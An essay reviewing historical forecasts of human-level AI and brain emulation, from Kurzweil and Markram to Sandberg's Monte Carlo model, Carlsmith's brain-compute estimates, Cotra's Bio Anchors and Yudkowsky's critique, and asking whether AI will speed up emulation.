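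Kurzweil knew that fast hardware would not be enough, and described two ways to get the software. In one, engineers would train large neural networks to understand language, and the networks would then read "all of the world's literature". He expected computers to be able to do this by the second decade of the century. The other, which he considered more promising, was to copy the brain's design, first by slicing and scanning frozen brains, and from about 2030 by sending billions of tiny robots through the capillaries of living ones.

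Kurzweil's 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near* predicted that a computer would pass for human in conversation by 2029. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* notes that he argued knowledge of the brain was growing exponentially, but did not show that it would be complete by the time the hardware was ready. A list of his predictions in the German magazine Computerwoche also includes a computer simulation of the entire human brain by 2025. The simulation prediction failed, but his date for human-level AI now looks reasonable because engineers took the route he had ranked second.

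In 2010 Chalmers doubted forecasts of this kind. He cited the statistician I. J. Good, who in 1965 had predicted an ultraintelligent machine by 2000, and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, who in 1996 had predicted a "singularity" by 2021. Neither prediction came true. Chalmers thought hardware trends were a poor guide because AI still needed the right algorithms, and said he would be surprised to see human-level AI before about 2040.

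### Forecasts of a simulated brain

Henry Markram, head of the Blue Brain Project, made the boldest forecast of a brain simulation. He told the TED Global conference in July 2009 that building a human brain was possible and that "we can do it in 10 years". He said that if the project succeeded, his team would send a hologram to give a talk at TED.

Blue Brain was then simulating about 10,000 neurons, with roughly one processor for each. *Artificial Brain in 10 Years?* (2009), a blog post written that week, pointed out that simulating 100 billion neurons would take ten million such supercomputers. If processing power doubled every 18 months, a single supercomputer would match that capacity in about 36 years, in 2045. The post considered only hardware. Blue Brain closed in 2024 without having simulated even a whole mouse brain that behaved like a real one.

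Dharmendra Modha of IBM predicted, more modestly, that by 2019 the largest supercomputer would simulate the basic elements of a human brain in real time. Scientific American's *When Will We Be Able to Build Brains Like Ours?* describes his quarrel with Markram. Modha had announced a simulation the size of a cat's brain, made of simplified neurons without dendrites, and Markram called it a "hoax". Neither man's simulation had senses or a body, and the activity in both looked more like sleep or epilepsy than like a cat's behaviour. Modha's forecast came closer than Markram's but was also wrong. Even Fudan University's later simulation of 86 billion simple neurons ran at least 65 times slower than a brain.

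Sandberg and Bostrom were more careful in their 2008 roadmap. They asked when $1 million would buy a fast enough computer if prices kept falling, but did not predict when anyone would emulate a brain. They used two trends: processing power per dollar rose tenfold every 3.7 years for supercomputers and every 6.4 years for ordinary computers.

| Level of detail | Enough memory | Enough speed, faster trend | Enough speed, slower trend |
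|---|---|---|---|
| 4: spiking network | 2019 | 2019 | 2042 |
| 5: electrophysiology | 2019 | 2033 | 2068 |
| 6: metabolome | 2029 | 2044 | 2087 |
| 10: single molecules | 2069 | 2111 | 2201 |

Sandberg and Bostrom concluded that if level 5 was enough, human emulation should be possible before mid-century. The earliest dates in their table were too early. They estimated that level 4 needed 10¹⁸ operations a second, but in 2020 $1 million bought about 10¹⁶. At their two rates of improvement, $1 million would buy the needed speed 7 to 13 years later, between 2027 and 2033. That is about halfway between their two estimates for level 4, so the range has held up well.

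"Whole Brain Emulation: A Roadmap" wrongly predicted that speed would be a more serious problem than memory. It estimated that $1 million would buy 8 petabytes of memory by 2019, but El Capitan, a supercomputer that cost far more than that, still has less memory.

A hardware date is also only the earliest possible date for an emulation, since someone has to scan a brain and make sense of the scan. Sandberg (2014), in *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, tried to include these steps. A Monte Carlo model draws its uncertain inputs at random, works out the result, and repeats this many times to see how the results are spread. Sandberg ran 100,000 scenarios with these inputs:

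| Input | How the model chose it |
|---|---|
| Level of detail | At random, usually within about one level of electrophysiology |
| Budget for the computer | At random, between $1 million and $1 billion |
| Future price of computing | From curves fitted to past prices, which eventually level off |
| Start of large-scale scanning research | At random, within 30 years |
| Time to develop the scanner | Typically about 10 years from that start |
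| Time to learn to turn a scan into a working model | Counted from the same start, but much more variable |

An emulation needs all three technologies, so in each scenario it arrives with the last of them:

arrival = the latest of (hardware date, scanning date, neuroscience date)

In 20% of scenarios, computers never became powerful enough for an emulation. In the rest, the median arrival date was 2064, half of the dates fell between 2053 and 2080, and only 2.4% came before 2040. Across all scenarios, the chance of an emulation by 2064 was 0.8 × 0.5 = 40%. With a different set of past computer prices, 51% of scenarios never produced an emulation, and the median for the rest was 2059.

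Sandberg warned readers to take the results "with a great deal of salt", because the inputs were mostly his own guesses. He also assumed that the brain is computable and that a scan can capture what matters. Hardware was the last technology to arrive in 56% of the successful scenarios, and scanning in 8%. Those proportions now look wrong, since simulations of simple neurons have reached human scale while the largest maps of mammal brains cover about a cubic millimetre. The model did not limit the scanning budget, though scanning would be one of the largest costs. It is too early to judge the median.

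### The brain as a yardstick for training

Carlsmith's 2020 report brought Moravec's approach up to date. He wrote it for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation that wanted to know when advanced AI might arrive, and consulted more than 30 experts. He used four methods:

- estimating the arithmetic needed to model the brain's mechanisms in enough detail to do the same tasks
- scaling up from a part of the brain, such as the retina, whose job computers can already do
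- using the brain's energy consumption and the laws of physics to set an upper limit
- using the rate at which signals travel between parts of the brain, a method he discussed only briefly

Carlsmith gave the most weight to the first method, which produced figures between 10¹³ and 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. He concluded that it was more likely than not that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s would be enough to match the brain's performance, and he put the chance of needing more than 10²¹ at less than 10%. The minimum could be lower than these estimates, because a program might do the same tasks more efficiently than the brain does.

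He added that computers this fast already existed, but that this did not mean human-level AI was coming soon, because someone still had to create the software. In machine learning, creating the software means training it, which takes far more computation than running it. One image-recognition network used about 10¹⁰ operations to classify a picture, but training it took 10¹⁹, a billion times as many.

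Ajeya Cotra, a colleague of Carlsmith's, therefore estimated when developers could afford to train a network as capable as a brain. In her 2020 report, known as "Bio Anchors", she used several biological quantities to guess how much computation the training would take. Some guesses started from the computing power of one brain, while the most extreme counted the computation done by every animal brain in the history of evolution. She averaged the guesses, weighting them by how plausible she found them, and compared the result with the computation developers were likely to have each year. According to *Biological Anchors*, she put the chance of transformative AI (AI powerful enough to transform the world) arriving at 10% by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100.

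*What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) compares the report's forecasts with what happened. Cotra was right that AI would improve mainly through larger training runs, and close on how much companies would spend. Her biggest mistake was expecting better algorithms to make each unit of computation about 1.3 times as effective every year, when the true figure was about 3. Together with growth in computing power, this faster algorithmic progress made "effective compute" grow 10.7-fold a year, compared with 3.6-fold in her model.

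A simplified version of the calculation shows how much this matters. If effective compute has to grow by a factor F and multiplies by g each year, the wait in years is

log F / log g

| Yearly growth | Wait if AI needs 10¹² times more | Wait if AI needs 10¹⁵ times more |
|---|---|---|
| 3.6-fold | 22 years | 27 years |
| 10.7-fold | 12 years | 15 years |

Making the brain-based requirement a thousand times larger adds three to five years. Using the wrong growth rate adds ten or more.

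Cotra based her estimate of how fast algorithms improve mainly on one study of AlexNet, an image-recognition program from 2012. The computation needed to match AlexNet had fallen 44-fold in seven years, halving about every 16 months. She assumed slower progress for transformative AI, and wrote that she had spent less time on this part of the model than on any other. Later research found that algorithms improve much faster on hard tasks than on easy ones such as matching AlexNet.

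In 2025 John Crox put the measured growth rates into Tom Davidson's later version of the model, and the predicted date moved from 2043 to 2030. It is impressive that the new date matches what forecasters now expect, but nobody can yet check whether it is right.

### Yudkowsky's objection

Yudkowsky thought the whole approach was mistaken. In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), he argued that the date of AI depends on three things:

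1. how much computing power is available
2. how much people know about building AI
3. how much computing power AI needs, given what people know

Of the three, forecasters know how to plot only the first on a graph. The brain shows how much computation one design uses, but engineers will build a different one. Yudkowsky compared this with energy. The brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would predict that AI will arrive when computers can draw 20 watts, because brains and computers use energy so differently. He expected comparisons of their computation to be equally useless.

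He was also confident that a human-level mind could run on less computation than a brain uses. Neurons rarely fire more than 200 times a second, so the brain has to do a huge number of things at once, whereas a chip can do billions of steps a second in sequence. A fast serial machine can simulate a slower parallel one, but the reverse is often impossible.

Later events support Yudkowsky's claim that estimates of the brain's computation don't determine how much computation AI needs. At Carlsmith's 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, a brain does about 10²⁴ operations in its first 30 years. Training GPT-3, the leading language model of 2020, took about 10²³. The computation used for the largest training runs then grew more than threefold a year, so it passed 10²⁴ by about 2022, but that year's models were not as capable as people. Matching 30 years of a brain's computation was not enough with the methods of the time,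 and nobody knows how much computation the best possible methods would need.

His criticism of Cotra's estimate of algorithmic progress was also right. He pointed out that her assumptions implied AI had become only about 50 times more efficient since 2006. Someone using 2006 methods should then have been able to match the AI of 2021 with 50 times the computing power, which he found hard to believe.

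Yudkowsky was right that Cotra's median was too late, but he also expected that, if AI took decades, it would come from a new approach that nobody could yet describe. So far it has come from larger and better versions of the approach Cotra was studying, as she expected. Her useful predictions came from the trends in spending, chips and algorithms. The brain figures contributed little beyond a very rough idea of the scale of the problem.

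### How AI arrived

Developers built today's AI by training artificial neural networks, not by scanning brains. They start with a large network whose connection strengths are random numbers, give it a passage of text, and have it predict what comes next. An algorithm then adjusts each strength slightly to make the correct continuation more likely. After trillions of such predictions, the network has learned a great deal about language and the world. The developers then train it further on tasks such as programming and mathematics, rewarding correct answers.

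Neuroscience supplied the original idea of a network of simple units that add up their inputs, much as point neurons do. But no one copied the connections from an animal, and training sets their strengths. Training also made Chalmers's distinction between hardware and software less useful than it seemed in 2010. AI needed better software, but faster computers were a large part of how people got it, because training turns computation and data into software that nobody could have written by hand.

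By 2026 this method had produced very capable systems. When Anthropic launched its model Claude Fable 5 that year, the company described it as state-of-the-art on nearly every test they had tried, with exceptional results in software engineering, scientific research and other skilled work.

Progress can also be measured by how long a person would need to do the tasks that AI can do. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* reported in the same year that AI could already do most tasks that take people seconds and a growing share of those that take hours, and was close to doing tasks that take a full day.

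Forecast dates have also moved earlier. According to the same article, most forecasts now put human-level AI between the late 2020s and the 2040s, and people who give later dates mainly expect the present approach to fail.

Whether human-level AI already exists depends on which tasks count. AI already does some computer work better than an average person, who would need years of training to write professional software or help with scientific research. But this doesn't show that AI can do physical work, such as repairing a roof.

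Brain emulation is much further away. The neuroscientists surveyed in 2024 gave a median date of 2125 for a 50% chance of emulating a human brain, and Sandberg's model gave 2064.

### What this means for the emulation argument

Chalmers concluded that human-level AI would come within centuries, and that now looks very likely to be true. But the progress that makes it look likely did not come from emulating a brain, so it is not evidence for his premise that people will be able to emulate one.

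The success of trained networks is better evidence against one argument that AI is impossible. Landgrebe and Smith argued that the only way to build human-level AI is to emulate the brain and nervous system. Systems that don't emulate a brain now write software and help with scientific research, which makes that premise very hard to defend. Their success is weaker evidence against Penrose's argument, because it doesn't show that a computer can do everything human mathematicians can.

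The success of training also makes the emulation argument nearly useless for predicting dates. An emulation would set a latest date for human-level AI, but a limit of 2064 or 2125 adds little when most AI forecasts now give earlier dates. The argument would matter again only if progress by training stopped well short of human level or governments banned training for a long time.

Some critics would answer that these systems still don't think as people do. Van Rooij and colleagues predicted that any AI built in the next few decades was extremely unlikely to resemble a human mind. They may be right. A child learns to speak from far less language than a model is trained on, and high scores can't show that a system reaches its answers the way a person does.

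But this is an objection to calling AI human-like, not to calling it capable. Emulation would copy how people think, while training only has to produce the right results. If the missing human-like qualities also limited what AI could do, progress should have stalled as training runs grew. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* points out that progress has so far been mostly smooth and predictable. Studying brains is still useful for understanding human thought or preserving a particular person's mind, but it is much less useful for predicting when machines will be able to do most human work.

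### Whether AI will speed up emulation

AI may now help people emulate a brain, which reverses the order in Chalmers's argument. Systems such as PATHFINDER already do much of the proofreading in brain mapping, and more capable AI could take over the rest. It could also design experiments, write simulation software and search for simpler models of neurons. The neuroscientists' dates may therefore be too late, particularly if they expected people to do most of this work.

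However, AI can't eliminate the physical work of preparing and photographing a brain. In one recent demonstration of expansion microscopy, a standard microscope took 6.5 hours to image a thousandth of a cubic millimetre of tissue. Running all year, it would cover about 1.3 cubic millimetres, so a human brain would take about 900,000 years. Faster microscopes scan about 56 times as quickly, but not yet in fine enough detail. Even if engineers solved that problem, scanning a brain in one year would take about 16,000 microscopes, which would cost $3.2 billion at $200,000 each.

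Learning may be harder to model than wiring, because a scan can't show how synapses change over hours and days. To find the rules behind these changes, researchers could grow neurons in a dish, stimulate them, and examine what happened inside. The neurons take one to three months to mature, no matter how intelligent the person or AI planning the experiment is. Simulating the molecules in a synapse would avoid the wait, but it currently costs far more than the experiment. Better algorithms could lower that cost, and AI is becoming good at the kind of work needed to find them.

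Researchers would also want to emulate a mouse successfully before destroying a human brain to scan it. They would have to do much of this in sequence, because they can't tell what a scan must record until they have a working model. Even with AI that could do all the intellectual work and billions of dollars to spend, six months would be a very optimistic estimate for the whole process. A year or more is more likely, and a serious mistake at any stage could add years.

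It is less clear who would pay for an emulation. By the memory estimates given earlier, one human emulation would occupy 4,500 to 9,000 AI chips. If each chip costs $2 an hour to rent, running it would cost $9,000 to $18,000 an hour, far more than employing the person it copies. The same chips could run hundreds of copies of an AI model instead. An emulation would make sense only for purposes that require a human mind, such as medical research or an attempt to survive death.

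A long international ban on more advanced AI could change this. Some people hope that emulations of trusted individuals could then help make AI safe before development resumed. The ban would have to last until the emulations were ready, and the people running them would need to be sure that no small error in the model had changed the person's judgement.
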